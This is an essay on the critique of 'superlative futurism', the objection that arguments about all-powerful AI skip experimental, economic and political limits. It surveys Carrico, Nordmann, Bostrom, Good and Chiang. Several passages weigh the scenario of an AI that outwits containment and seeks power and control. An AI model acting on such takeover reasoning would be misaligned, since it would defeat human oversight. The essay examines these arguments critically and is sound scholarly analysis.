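# Superlative futurism: the objection that arguments from an all-powerful AI skip over real-world limits

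## What the objection says

Superlative futurism is a way of thinking about technology in which practical questions about what engineers can build turn into hopes of transcendence through superintelligence, vastly increased powers and limitless abundance. The name comes from the critic Dale Carrico, who meant it as a reproach. There is also a fearful version, in which the all-powerful machine ruins its makers. Both versions assume an AI so capable that experiments, supply chains, institutions and opponents no longer constrain it. The objection is that imagining such an AI does not remove these real-world limits. Many critics make this objection without using Carrico's vocabulary. Defenders answer that the limits are weaker than they look, or that their arguments never needed an all-powerful AI.

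### The inference in steps

The disputed piece of reasoning goes like this, with X standing for any very large feat:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could do X.
2. Such an AI may come.
3. So people should expect X.
4. So they can ignore whatever now prevents X.

In a hopeful version of the argument, X is solving climate change. A sufficiently capable AI could find cheap clean energy and a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and such an AI may arrive within decades. The conclusion is that AI will solve climate change, so the slow work on power grids, permits and treaties hardly matters. In a fearful version, X is taking control of the world. A sufficiently capable AI could outwit anyone who tried to contain it, and such an AI may arrive. The conclusion is that AI will take control whatever anyone does, so there is no point in discussing guards, rival systems or the off switch.

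In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to both forms within a few pages. He wrote that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology would be capable of eliminating disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and that the first superintelligence would also, "quite possibly", be able to thwart any attempt to keep it from its top goal. But he hedged the second claim, and he concluded that designers should take great care over the machine's initial goals, not that nothing anyone does will help. The four steps are cruder than Bostrom's argument, but they are useful for finding where a longer argument might go wrong.

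The objection applies, for example, to Bostrom's mention of nanotechnology. His superintelligence would clean up the environment using molecular manufacturing, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. This relies on the paper's earlier claim that the first superintelligence would probably develop any technology now foreseeable, and do so "speedily". The objection is mostly about that assumption of speed.

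### Superintelligence and maximal AI

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than "the best human brains in practically every field", including creative work in science, wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes Deep Blue, the chess computer, because it was good at only one thing. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect. Bostrom keeps the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Miles Brundage (2015) paraphrases it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas.

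The definition of superintelligence compares a machine with people but leaves open how much the machine can get done. A maximal AI is one that someone assumes can do anything not shown to be impossible, which is a much stronger assumption. A machine could be a better chemist than anyone alive and still have to wait six weeks for a culture to grow, or be a better general than anyone and have no army. Some tasks also leave no room for improvement. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) accounts for this by excluding noughts and crosses from his definition of superintelligence, because people already play it about as well as anything can.

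Readers blur the two all the same. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, summarised Bostrom's book as predicting an "almost omnipotent superintelligence". Bostrom had given some excuse for this, having written in 2003 that the first superintelligence might be able to bring about almost any possible outcome. But there he was drawing a conclusion, from the machine's skill at planning and from the technologies it might develop. Someone who goes straight from the definition to the near-omnipotence has skipped the part that needed arguing. (I. J. Good's argument that such a machine would design still better machines is the best-known attempt to supply it.)

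### Friction, and four senses of "could"

Friction is whatever stands between knowing how to do something and doing it. Suppose an AI has produced a flawless design for a plant that filters carbon dioxide out of the air. Some of the remaining friction is physical, because the gas is thinly spread and separating it takes a minimum amount of energy that no design can reduce. Some is experimental. The filter material may start to crumble in its third winter, and finding that out takes three winters of testing or a good enough simulation. There is also economic friction, since steel, factories and money all have other uses, and organisational friction, since firms and agencies have to hire, plan, inspect and coordinate. Political friction includes laws, towns that refuse the pipeline and governments that want other countries to pay. It matters most in the fearful form of the inference, because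 it includes everyone who would fight back.

None of these frictions has a fixed size. A better design uses less steel, and a better simulation replaces some of the winters of testing. How far friction shrinks as intelligence rises is a hard factual question, which the inference in its bare form omits.

It avoids doing so through the word "could" in step 1. Philosophers call claims about what could or must be the case modal claims, and there are at least four standards that such a claim might have to meet:

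- Conceivable: the description of X contains no contradiction.
- Physically possible: no law of nature rules X out.
- Feasible: someone could bring X about with the resources, knowledge and time they will actually have.
- Probable: the evidence gives good reason to expect X.

Each standard on the list is harder to meet than the one before, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the next. A machine that restores the pre-industrial atmosphere over a weekend is conceivable, and it may be consistent with the laws of nature. But it isn't feasible with the world's present factories and power stations, and nobody should plan around it.

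Support for step 1 usually shows only that X is physically possible. Often it shows even less, only that nobody has proved X impossible, which is a fact about human knowledge. Step 3 is a claim about probability. To get from possibility to probability, the argument must also show that X is feasible despite every kind of friction just listed. A reader who takes "could" in its weak sense in step 1 and in its strong sense by step 3 has accepted the conclusion without seeing a reason for it.

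A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Let A be the arrival of the AI, F the feasibility of X for that AI in the circumstances it finds, and D its (or its owners') going ahead and doing X with nobody managing to stop them. The probability of getting X by this route is then

P(A) × P(F, given A) × P(D, given A and F).

If each of the three factors is one half, the product is one eighth; if each is 0.95, it is about 0.86. Nothing said so far shows that the higher estimates are wrong. The objection applies to arguments that give reasons only for the first factor and then state the product.

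### Nordmann's "if and then"

The objection predates the current interest in AI. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) raised it about nanotechnology, which was then attracting forecasts of immortality, thought-reading machines and global abundance, and much ethical debate about how to cope with them. He noticed a common type of if-and-then statement that starts with a merely possible development and moves to a consequence that demands attention now. By the second half of the sentence, the "if" has dropped away and the development looks inevitable. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

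His clearest case concerns ageing. It is legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Dropping the "if" turns this into the charge that anyone who doubts whether research can deliver immortality any time soon is complicit in murder, which treats a doubt about what is possible as a moral failing.

Another of his cases concerns patients who could not move and were learning to spell words on a computer screen by concentrating. In 2002 they managed 2 bits a minute, and about four years later they managed 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop on these devices included, without endorsement or criticism, an extrapolation that similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that steering a device by concentrating is a different achievement from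 communicating thoughts, so no existing trend led from one to the other. A forecast made this way can still come true, but his point was that the minutes gave no reason to believe it.

Nordmann contrasts the if-and-then with the response to global warming. He says the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any new capabilities or breakthroughs in basic science, and then looked for ways to slow it. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water" is also a conditional about the future, but it prompts people to check present conditions to see whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can interrupt them. The if-and-then omits that check. Nordmann thought much of the nanotechnology debate omitted it by assuming that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible, meaning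 that people can build it.

He had no objection to thought experiments. Philosophers could imagine evil demons and brains in vats, as long as they didn't believe in them. He worried that people were presenting imagined scenarios as foresight, which used up scarce ethical attention.

Nordmann's paper also discusses AI, but less convincingly. He quotes Bostrom's 2006 statement that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could turn out false, and that it is therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann treats this as another if-and-then, an inference from "nobody can be sure" to "equally likely". Bostrom's wording suggests that reading in one place, where he calls the assumption that AI is impossible or thousands of years away "at least as unwarranted" as its opposite. But he concludes only that people should consider the possibility, and uncertainty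 is enough to support that.

### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache's 2008 reply to Nordmann bears directly on the fearful form of the inference. She argued that some very unlikely events would be so bad that the course of action with the best net benefits includes preparing for them. Restricting ethics to likely futures would therefore exclude some of its most important work.

The reasoning is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss L by an amount d, it is worth taking when d × L exceeds its cost. If a million lives are at stake, a precaution that lowers the risk by one in a hundred thousand saves ten lives on average, which justifies a fair amount of trouble even though nobody expects the disaster. So an argument based on fear that concludes only that we should prepare does not need step 3, and an objection to step 3 does not refute it.

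In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and the science-studies scholar Arie Rip reply that the case for early reflection on remote possibilities overlooks opportunity costs. Ethicists who spend time on machines that read thoughts have less time for brain implants that already alter patients' moods. This is fair, but Roache can accept it, since any honest cost-benefit analysis includes the value of the alternatives, and the disagreement is then about how large the costs and benefits are.

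In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Sven Ove Hansson criticizes reliance on "mere possibility arguments", that is, arguments for avoiding an action because it can lead to something terrible, or for pursuing it because it can lead to something wonderful. Such arguments are sometimes sound. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a newly finished pistol and puts it to his head for a joke, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. But almost any action can conceivably lead to almost anything, so people can construct any number of these arguments, for any side. They can easily point in opposite directions, as in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might ruin everything, but he then favoured building one, with great care, as soon as possible because it might also prevent other catastrophes.

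Hansson proposes looking for evidence that distinguishes one possibility from another. Roache had cited the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Hansson points out that particles of the same or higher energy strike the Earth from space all the time without destroying it.

High stakes can justify acting on a small probability, but someone still has to estimate that probability, and "nobody has shown it to be impossible" is not an estimate. Roache's argument also doesn't support the bald fearful form of the inference. If AI will take control whatever anyone does, no precaution lowers the risk, so d is zero and preparing is a waste of effort. The argument counts against the hopeful form, because a modest chance that AI will solve climate change is a poor reason to stop cutting emissions, given what happens if it doesn't.

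The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald later took a position between the two camps. He accepts speculation about future technology as long as writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not present it as applied ethics.

### Three claims that people run together

"AI won't be able to do that" can mean several things, and disputes about AI go wrong when the parties pick different ones.

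The objection can mean that AI will not become very capable. In a 2015 remark that Brundage quotes, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that research might one day run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, though he added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess. Commentators at the time also liked to list the failings of existing AI systems. Brundage complains that this misses an argument about systems that might be decades away, and Nielsen likens it to refuting a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles.

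The objection can instead mean that friction will remain however capable AI becomes. Nielsen takes seriously the view that scientific progress has bottlenecks other than intelligence, because science depends on many facts that people cannot deduce and have to observe, sometimes over long periods. On this view, an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little. He thinks superintelligence would clear many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) states the opposing premise, that human brain power is "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If that is right, more intelligence speeds up nearly everything.

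It can also mean that a particular argument leaves out steps it needs to support its conclusion. This is the objection proper, and a person can hold it while expecting AI to be enormously capable and having no settled view about friction. A defender can meet it by giving reasons to think that the relevant friction will be overcome, or by drawing a weaker conclusion that doesn't need the missing steps.

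The objection also applies to the critics who make it. Showing that an argument for X fails does not show that X won't happen. A critic who claims that X won't happen because laboratories are slow or governments are obstinate is making a forecast, which also needs evidence.

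## Dale Carrico's critique of superlative futurism

Carrico objects to the missing steps and offers an explanation of why people leave them out. He taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded, from 2004 to 2008, so he was writing about a circle he had worked in. He argued with its members on his blog, Amor Mundi (2009), and made his case more compactly in two essays. *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007) is a short outline, and *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013) is a longer essay for the journal Existenz.

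The 2013 essay contains a version of the four-step inference. According to Carrico, futurologists reason that because people are gaining ever more control over matter, whatever is logically possible and desirable will inevitably become practically possible in time. This reasoning moves directly from "conceivable" to "feasible", and "inevitably" makes the claim stronger than "probable".

### Mainstream futurology and superlative futurism

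Carrico uses "mainstream futurology" to mean the ordinary forecasting in think-tank papers, World Bank reports, boardroom presentations and TED talks. Its practitioners claim to spot trends and sketch scenarios for other people to plan around. Carrico distrusts this work too. He thinks a trend is a story someone tells about past events, so it can't drive future ones, and he compares scenarios to science fiction without the plot or characters.

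Superlative futurism takes the same exaggeration much further, from an anti-ageing cream advertiser's promise of younger skin to a promise that people need not die. In Carrico's view, superlative futurists also hold their beliefs differently. They join membership organisations, gather around admired leaders and expect to live in the future they describe.

Carrico's main complaint is that superlative futurists take a problem people could work on today, such as healthcare or security policy, and redirect interest in it towards a hope of transcendence. He sorts these hopes by the omnipredicates, the attributes that theologians have traditionally ascribed to God: omniscience (knowing everything), omnipotence (being able to do anything) and omnibenevolence (being perfectly good). Each has a technological substitute that displaces a worldly question.

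| Attribute of God | Substitute in 2007 | Substitute in 2013 | Worldly question it displaces (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Network security and usable software |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Supercapacitation | Medical research and access to healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Superabundance | General welfare |

Carrico complains that discussions of network security turn into discussions of how to make a future superintelligence friendly. That doesn't help a hospital decide who may read its patients' records, who pays for updates and who is responsible for a leak.

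The change in the omnipotence row improved the scheme. Living for a thousand years doesn't make anyone all-powerful, whereas "supercapacitation" covers enhancing bodies and uploading minds to computers, with long life as one part of it. The match between abundance and perfect goodness is still loose, since abundance isn't a moral quality, though perhaps the thought is that a good God would leave nobody in want. The scheme also has no obvious place for the fearful argument's AI, which overpowers everyone who opposes it. That would be a sort of omnipotence, but Carrico puts AI under omniscience and keeps omnipotence for what people hope to become themselves.

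### Whether the attributes conflict

One of Carrico's two main arguments is that the omnipredicates conflict with one another, so no technology could deliver them together. He takes the conflicts from theology. A God able to do anything could always depart from what God had foreseen, so it is hard to see how God could know everything in advance. A perfectly good God who knew of every horror and could prevent it would apparently do so, yet horrors happen. (Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge whether God has good reasons.) Carrico concludes that a godlike humanity would still be finite and that people will always need one another. His argument moves from a description to the conclusion that nothing fits it, the reverse of Anselm's attempt to prove God's existence from a definition.

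This objection works less well against a machine than against God. The difficulty about horrors depends on God having been there all along, whereas a machine that starts up in 2040 couldn't have prevented the Black Death. The difficulty about foreknowledge arises only when knowledge and power are unlimited. An experienced ship's pilot foresees more and can do more than a novice, and a machine could surpass the pilot at both without contradiction. Even a maximal AI avoids the objection, because its supposed powers exclude anything proved impossible, including contradictions.

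Carrico partly concedes this. In 2007 he wrote that of course no technology could literally deliver the omnipredicates. He suggested that superlative futurists were shrinking them to something that sounds achievable, much as a child pictures God as an old man with a long beard. But shrinking omniscience to superintelligence removes the contradiction, so a critic then has to argue about superintelligence itself. Pointing out that an AI would be finite also settles little, because a finite army can still occupy a town without the townspeople's consent.

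Lincoln Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, gave a related reply from within transhumanism, the movement for extending human capacities through technology. He agreed with Carrico that superlatives are nonsensical and do practical harm, but he denied that transhumanism relies on them. He pointed out that some theologies concern gods who progress, and that the usual attack on infinite attributes doesn't apply to such gods. A transhumanist can likewise hope for longer lives and greater intelligence without expecting every limit to vanish.

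Carrico suggested that transhumanism without its superlatives would be no more than his own politics, which Cannon summarized as universal healthcare and pro-choice policies. Cannon thought something distinctive would remain, including a power to move people that he was happy to call religious, and he expected it to outlast "eloquent moderation". This shows that a modest transhumanism is possible, but Cannon gave no evidence of how many transhumanists hold it.

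### Anissimov and the three goals

Some transhumanists embraced the superlatives. HedWeb's *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS* predicts that ubiquitous AI will "shortly" open every cubic metre of the biosphere to surveillance and compassionate management, so that wild animals need no longer starve or eat one another.

The transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov replied to Carrico by calling his list of superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance "a perfect summary of what we want and need". Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* reproduces much of his post, which gives a route to each. Scientists would uncover the mechanisms of ageing and counteract them faster than they do damage. Superintelligence might take decades or longer. Abundance would come from programmable machines that copy themselves using easily available materials. Anissimov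 expected all this to be very hard but "seemingly inevitable as long as civilization continues to progress", though he saw no guarantee of success in our lifetime.

Carrico replied on Amor Mundi that these aren't goals, because they don't guide anyone's work. Someone working on a particular disease gets no help from hearing that medicine will one day deliver thousand-year lives. Carrico argued that if Anissimov simply favours better healthcare, software and manufacturing, nearly everyone agrees with him and nobody needs a movement. If he wants something at odds with the way people actually pursue those things, he is expressing a faith and shouldn't call it science.

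But a project can be controversial and still be science. Counteracting the mechanisms of ageing is a specific research programme. Many people would not put it first, and experiments could show it to be a dead end, but it is a goal in the ordinary sense, and a donor can act on it. Anissimov named the SENS Foundation as the leading organisation in the area and thought the research worth the money.

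Carrico's argument about inevitability is stronger. Anissimov's proviso that civilisation continue to progress excludes nearly everything that might go wrong, including failed experiments and lack of funding, so his claim is close to being true by definition. Anissimov also wrote that the first step towards making an advance available to everyone is to make it available to someone. That is true, but Carrico's question about access to healthcare concerns the later steps.

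### "Technology" as a single force

Carrico's other main argument is that technology in general does not exist, only particular devices and techniques that people use, mend, regulate, sell and throw away. Some are improving fast while others stall, so he thinks it makes no sense to say that technology as a whole is accelerating. He argues similarly that progress is always towards some end, and that people disagree about ends. A school that trains its pupils to excel in a compulsory exam has enhanced them in one respect, perhaps at the expense of their ability to think critically, and people may disagree about whether that is an improvement.

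Describing technology as a single advancing force hides the people who gain, lose and disagree. The sentence "technology will end scarcity" leaves out anyone who pays for the change, loses a job or objects. Carrico holds that such outcomes, if they are possible at all, depend on political struggles and on uncertain processes of "discovery, funding, testing, publication, education, regulation, maintenance, and equitable distribution". Most of these processes can slow or limit what a technology achieves.

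Even if an AI made most goods very cheap to produce, someone would still own the machines, and whether the result counted as abundance would depend on the terms on which everyone else got the goods. In the four-step inference, X is a single event that either happens or doesn't. For goals like abundance or "solving" climate change, this leaves out a dispute about what X is.

Carrico gives examples of promises about the future that affect present policy. In 2012 the head of ExxonMobil called climate change an engineering problem with an engineering solution. US senators wanted to raise the retirement age, citing futurologists on increasing lifespans, although by Carrico's account life expectancy at retirement was rising much more slowly for working people. Neither the oil executive nor the senators are superlative futurists, so these examples support his complaint about mainstream futurology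 better than his complaint about superintelligence.

The argument also proves less than Carrico wants. An aggregate can be worth measuring even if it has no essence. Economists estimate productivity growth across a whole economy even when some of its industries are declining. One invention can also speed up many others, as the electric motor did. Whether AI will do so is a factual question that we can't answer just by observing that technologies are plural.

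Carrico wrote in 2013 that AI's champions "have always only failed" in their expectations that it would arrive soon. Many of them trusted in Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. He thought adding transistors would no more produce a superintelligence than adding to a pile of sand or abacuses would.

The remark about failure is out of date. AI systems now hold conversations and write software at a level that no machine approached in 2013, so a critic can no longer rely on the field's record of disappointment. The comparison with sand holds up a little better. Building these systems took new methods, a great deal of data and enormous spending as well as faster chips, so they did not follow from faster chips by a law of nature. But the comparison is still flawed because, unlike sand, the faster chips were indispensable.

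Carrico writes more about hope than fear, but he does describe a mistake that fearful critics make. He calls people "supernative" if they oppose new technologies in the name of nature, and he says they tend to believe the superlative futurists' boasts. His example is C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* of planners with complete mastery over human nature. Lewis accepted that they would gain this mastery but doubted that they would use it well. Carrico prefers the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that the people a technology affects must decide in everyday language what it is worth. His criticism of Lewis would apply today to anyone who believes a company's account of its future AI and concludes that humanity is doomed.

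### Likeness to religion

Carrico thinks superlative futurism appeals to people because they are terrified of death and their own limits. He calls its followers infantile and compares their organisations to fundamentalist sects, with gurus and true believers. He is an atheist, but he says on Amor Mundi that he objects to religion only when it is passed off as science.

One reply is that a belief's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. People prayed for centuries to be saved from smallpox, and vaccination eventually ended the disease. Studying their prayers would not have shown whether the vaccine worked. Similarly, a person who hopes for a treatment for ageing out of terror may still be right about the treatment.

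Motives matter when one person relies on another's judgement. People who badly want a claim to be true are poor judges of the evidence for it, as are critics who badly want it to be false, so an outsider should discount the confidence of both and look at the evidence directly. Wishful thinking also doesn't easily explain fears of an all-powerful AI, because few people wish for their own extinction.

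Carrico also dismissed superlative futurists because scientists ignored them. In the Amor Mundi posts of April 2009, he told an opponent to consult citation indexes and said that nobody outside a small circle took figures such as Ray Kurzweil and Eric Drexler seriously for the claims at issue. Neglect by experts is some evidence against their claims for a reader who can't judge the science, but such neglect has since become much harder to cite.

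Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers focused on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They note that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have signed public warnings, but they judged many of the papers' claims bold and unsubstantiated.

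### The critique without the psychology

In the same 2009 posts, Carrico denies that the dispute is about predictions. He thinks the proper questions are literary and psychological ones about why superintelligence, long life and abundance seem so desirable and plausible to the people who hope for them. Those questions are reasonable to study, but answering them could not show whether a superintelligence will come, and by setting predictions aside Carrico gives up the means of showing that it won't.

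Much of Carrico's critique doesn't depend on his claims about futurists' psychology. He says that people who make extraordinary claims owe sceptics evidence of a kind that ordinary science accepts, and this holds whatever their motives. He also grants that intelligence is a natural phenomenon that science may one day explain, but adds that this possibility doesn't make today's preliminary understanding adequate. Someone with no fear of death could still make the mistake of treating what is possible in principle as nearly achieved.

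Carrico's questions about who gains, who loses and who disagrees also remain valid, and they are his most useful addition. They would still need answers if every technical obstacle disappeared. Nordmann had already made the point about possibility in 2007, without a theory of religion.

### Recent political versions

In December 2025 the magazine Noema published *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a version of the critique that is more about power than faith. In it, James O’Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes talk of superintelligence as "politics masked as predictions". Unlike Carrico, who was attacking what he saw as a fringe, O’Sullivan is attacking some of the most valuable companies in the world, whose leaders warn that AI could destroy humanity while they race to build it. He thinks the warnings help these companies because they make executives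 look like indispensable guardians and leave the public hearing less about warehouse workers timed and fired by software, or content moderators traumatised by their work.

O’Sullivan also tries to explain how a forecast comes to seem inevitable. People keep predicting human-level AI within five to twenty years, a range that justifies huge investment while postponing accountability. Investors fund the work because the breakthrough seems close, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research are then left short of funding, and the forecast helps bring about what it predicts.

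If that is right, the forecast might come true. O'Sullivan can accept this, because he argues that societies are choosing a path and could choose another. So his essay bears mainly on step 4 of the inference, where people stop attending to present problems, and much less on whether a superintelligence is feasible. His account of motives doesn't settle feasibility either, since a flood warning can be accurate even if it helps a firm sell flood barriers.

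He too compares writing about superintelligence to medieval theology, brilliant and intricate but cut off from the development of real AI systems. Unlike Carrico, he credits this abstract reasoning with clarifying questions about control and long-term risk that later helped more grounded work on policy.

O'Sullivan's own examples give mixed evidence on how far talk of superintelligence crowds out other concerns. He notes that the US executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, and that the EU's AI Act regulates present harms, though he thinks most political energy goes into speculative future systems. Bareis and colleagues have more systematic evidence. In the papers they reviewed, perspectives that considered infrastructure, social agency, the power of large technology companies and politics were scarce. Since they had selected papers mainly about existential risk,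 this is good evidence of a gap in that literature, but weaker evidence that governments or the public neglect present harms.

Some people who hold the superlative hope also ask the political question. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025) predicts that AI can provide more than enough clean energy, food, housing and healthcare for everyone, and a life better than the paradises of religion. It also argues that the few humans who will control the most advanced systems deserve as much attention as the danger of the systems. The proposed remedies overlap too. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns about extinction risk, co-drafted a Californian bill that would have made safety testing mandatory.

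In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, looks more broadly at speculation about AI, tracing it through science fiction, religious longing, academic work on existential risk and the industry's commercial interests. He wrote the overview for a conference, and it has circulated as a preprint since February 2026. His discussion of the verb "solve" is good. In a 2024 TED talk, Ramin Hasani said that with an AI that helps people understand mathematics, "we can solve the economy of the world". The remark doesn't connect the mathematics to wages, trade or taxes, and it's unclear what a solved economy would be.

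Grba also says that in stories about superintelligence, one can usually replace the word with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This is a useful test for a missing mechanism, and Hasani's remark fails it. The test is less useful against a writer who describes a mechanism, such as an AI that writes better code for its successor, because a reader can then ask whether the mechanism would work.

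He is less reliable on the arguments for danger. He argues against Bostrom that software built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But the usual argument, as O’Sullivan correctly reports, is that almost any ultimate goal would lead an AI to seek power and resources as a means to that goal.

Grba argues more generally that forecasters have no way to calibrate their predictions about superintelligence, because nobody has a precise definition of intelligence and a superintelligence would have no precedent. Jon Lindsay (2025) similarly complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that people define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as anything from human-level ability to a new form of transhuman life.

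Grba concludes that such speculations have no legitimate role in policymaking. But a government that ignores the possibility is in effect also relying on a forecast, and it knows just as little about the future. His practical advice is milder. He wants democratic scrutiny by people from many disciplines, who would be sceptical, stay open to breakthroughs and keep working on existing problems.

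## Arguments from a definition

Carrico's comparison with religion was mostly about what futurists want. Comparing their arguments with theological ones is more useful, because an argument with a faulty form fails regardless of its subject or what anyone hopes or fears. Their arguments are closer to the method theologians use to work out what God is like than to Anselm's proof that God exists, which critics of superintelligence usually choose for the comparison.

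### Anselm and the perfect island

In the *Proslogion*, written in about 1078, the monk Anselm of Canterbury tried to prove God's existence from a definition. Philosophers call his proof the ontological argument:

1. God is the greatest conceivable being.
2. Someone who denies that God exists still understands this description, so God exists at least in that person's mind.
3. It is greater to exist in reality than to exist only in the mind.
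4. So if God existed only in the mind, people could conceive of a greater being, namely one just like God that also existed in reality.
5. Nobody can conceive of anything greater than the greatest conceivable being, so God exists in reality.

Another monk, Gaunilo, replied by describing an island with more riches and delights than any other. Everyone understands the description, and an island that exists is better than one that doesn't, so by Anselm's reasoning the island must exist. Gaunilo thought it would be foolish to offer or accept this as a proof.

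Gaunilo's parody shows that something is wrong with Anselm's proof, but doesn't identify the faulty step. Anselm answered that the reasoning worked only for the greatest conceivable being. Later defenders added that one more palm tree can always improve an island, so there is no greatest conceivable island. A common diagnosis, which doesn't depend on islands, is that a definition settles what something must be like to fit a term, but not whether anything fits it. Anselm's definition can establish at most that if anything is the greatest conceivable being, it exists, and an atheist can agree with that.

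The four-step inference from "a sufficiently capable AI could do X" to "people should expect X" doesn't make this mistake. It relies on a separate premise, that such an AI may come, and people give evidence for that premise. Nobody seriously argues that a maximal AI must exist because existing would make it more capable.

### Perfect being theology

The claim that a maximal AI could do X looks more like perfect being theology. Theologians who use this method start from the idea that God is the greatest possible being, then ask which attributes would make a being greater. They reason that more power is better than less, so God must be omnipotent. They conclude in the same way that God is omniscient and perfectly good, which completes the set of omnipredicates.

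In *The Greatest Possible Being* (2018), the philosopher Jeff Speaks argues that theologians can't derive God's attributes from the idea of the greatest possible being. That being has only those attributes that some being could have. If no being could have unlimited power, the greatest possible being doesn't have it, even if it would be a good thing to have. Some attributes may also be possible separately but not in combination. So before theologians can derive any attribute, they must already know which attributes and combinations are possible, and they can't learn this from the idea of greatness.

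Speaks is writing about God, and the application to AI is not his. By definition, a maximal AI can do anything not shown to be impossible. If nobody has shown X to be impossible, then a maximal AI could do X. This argument is valid, but its conclusion follows only from the definition, which may not fit any machine that anyone could build. Before 1936, nobody had shown that a machine couldn't work out, for every possible calculation, whether it would eventually finish. By this argument, a maximal AI imagined in 1935 could have done it, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no machine can.

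The definition can even require feats that exclude each other. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has shown that either proving the conjecture or finding a counterexample is impossible. The definition, applied to each feat separately, therefore requires a maximal AI to be able to do both, though at most one is possible.

One possible repair is to define a maximal AI as one that can do anything that is actually possible. The argument then needs the premise that X is possible, and anyone who already knows that learns nothing more about X by bringing in the AI. Evidence for the premise has to come from something other than the idea of a maximal AI. For example, the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics must allow human-level thinking at that power.

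### Good's intelligence explosion

To get from a superintelligence to something much more powerful, most defenders start with the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
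2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 implicit. In this step, called recursive self-improvement, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one in turn. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of his 2013 report on the subject and remarks that many people have since questioned Good's word "unquestionably".

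Step 3 follows from the definition and needs no experiment to support it, because a machine that was bad at designing machines wouldn't count as ultraintelligent. But Good compares the machine with any single person, and teams design modern computers. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still do worse than a chip company that employs thousands of them. Running thousands of copies of the machine might solve this, but the argument would then depend on the cost of copies as well as the definition.

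"Better" also needs a comparison. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine and it is a far better designer than they are, then it can presumably improve on their work, including the machine itself. So one round of self-improvement more or less follows, unless the machine is already about as good as a machine can be. The definition leaves open how large that improvement and later ones would be.

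### Ted Chiang's comparison with Anselm

In a 2021 New Yorker article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared Good's passage with the ontological argument. He thought Good's argument relied too much on its definition. Chiang said that he was questioning the grounds for believing in an intelligence explosion and hadn't proved one impossible. Gaunilo's island likewise doesn't show that there is no God. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* went further than the comparison justifies when it summed it up as meaning that an explosion "probably won't happen".

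In one of his examples, it takes an IQ of 300 to raise anybody's intelligence, and a person with that IQ can raise others only to 200. That would be a marvellous achievement, but it would stop there, because the people raised to 200 couldn't raise anyone else. So someone far cleverer than everyone else may still be unable to make anything cleverer than themselves.

The example is sound, but nobody made the person with an IQ of 300, whereas people would have made Good's first ultraintelligent machine. In doing so, they would have shown that a designer can produce something more intelligent than itself. If the machine couldn't do the same, there would have to be a reason, such as the next improvement being much harder than the last.

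Chiang's other example is a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the program runs faster. If a slow but thorough compiler compiles its own code, it produces a faster version of itself. Compiling the same code again with the faster version brings no further gain, because the rules for rearranging instructions haven't changed. Somebody has to think of better rules to make the compiler any faster.

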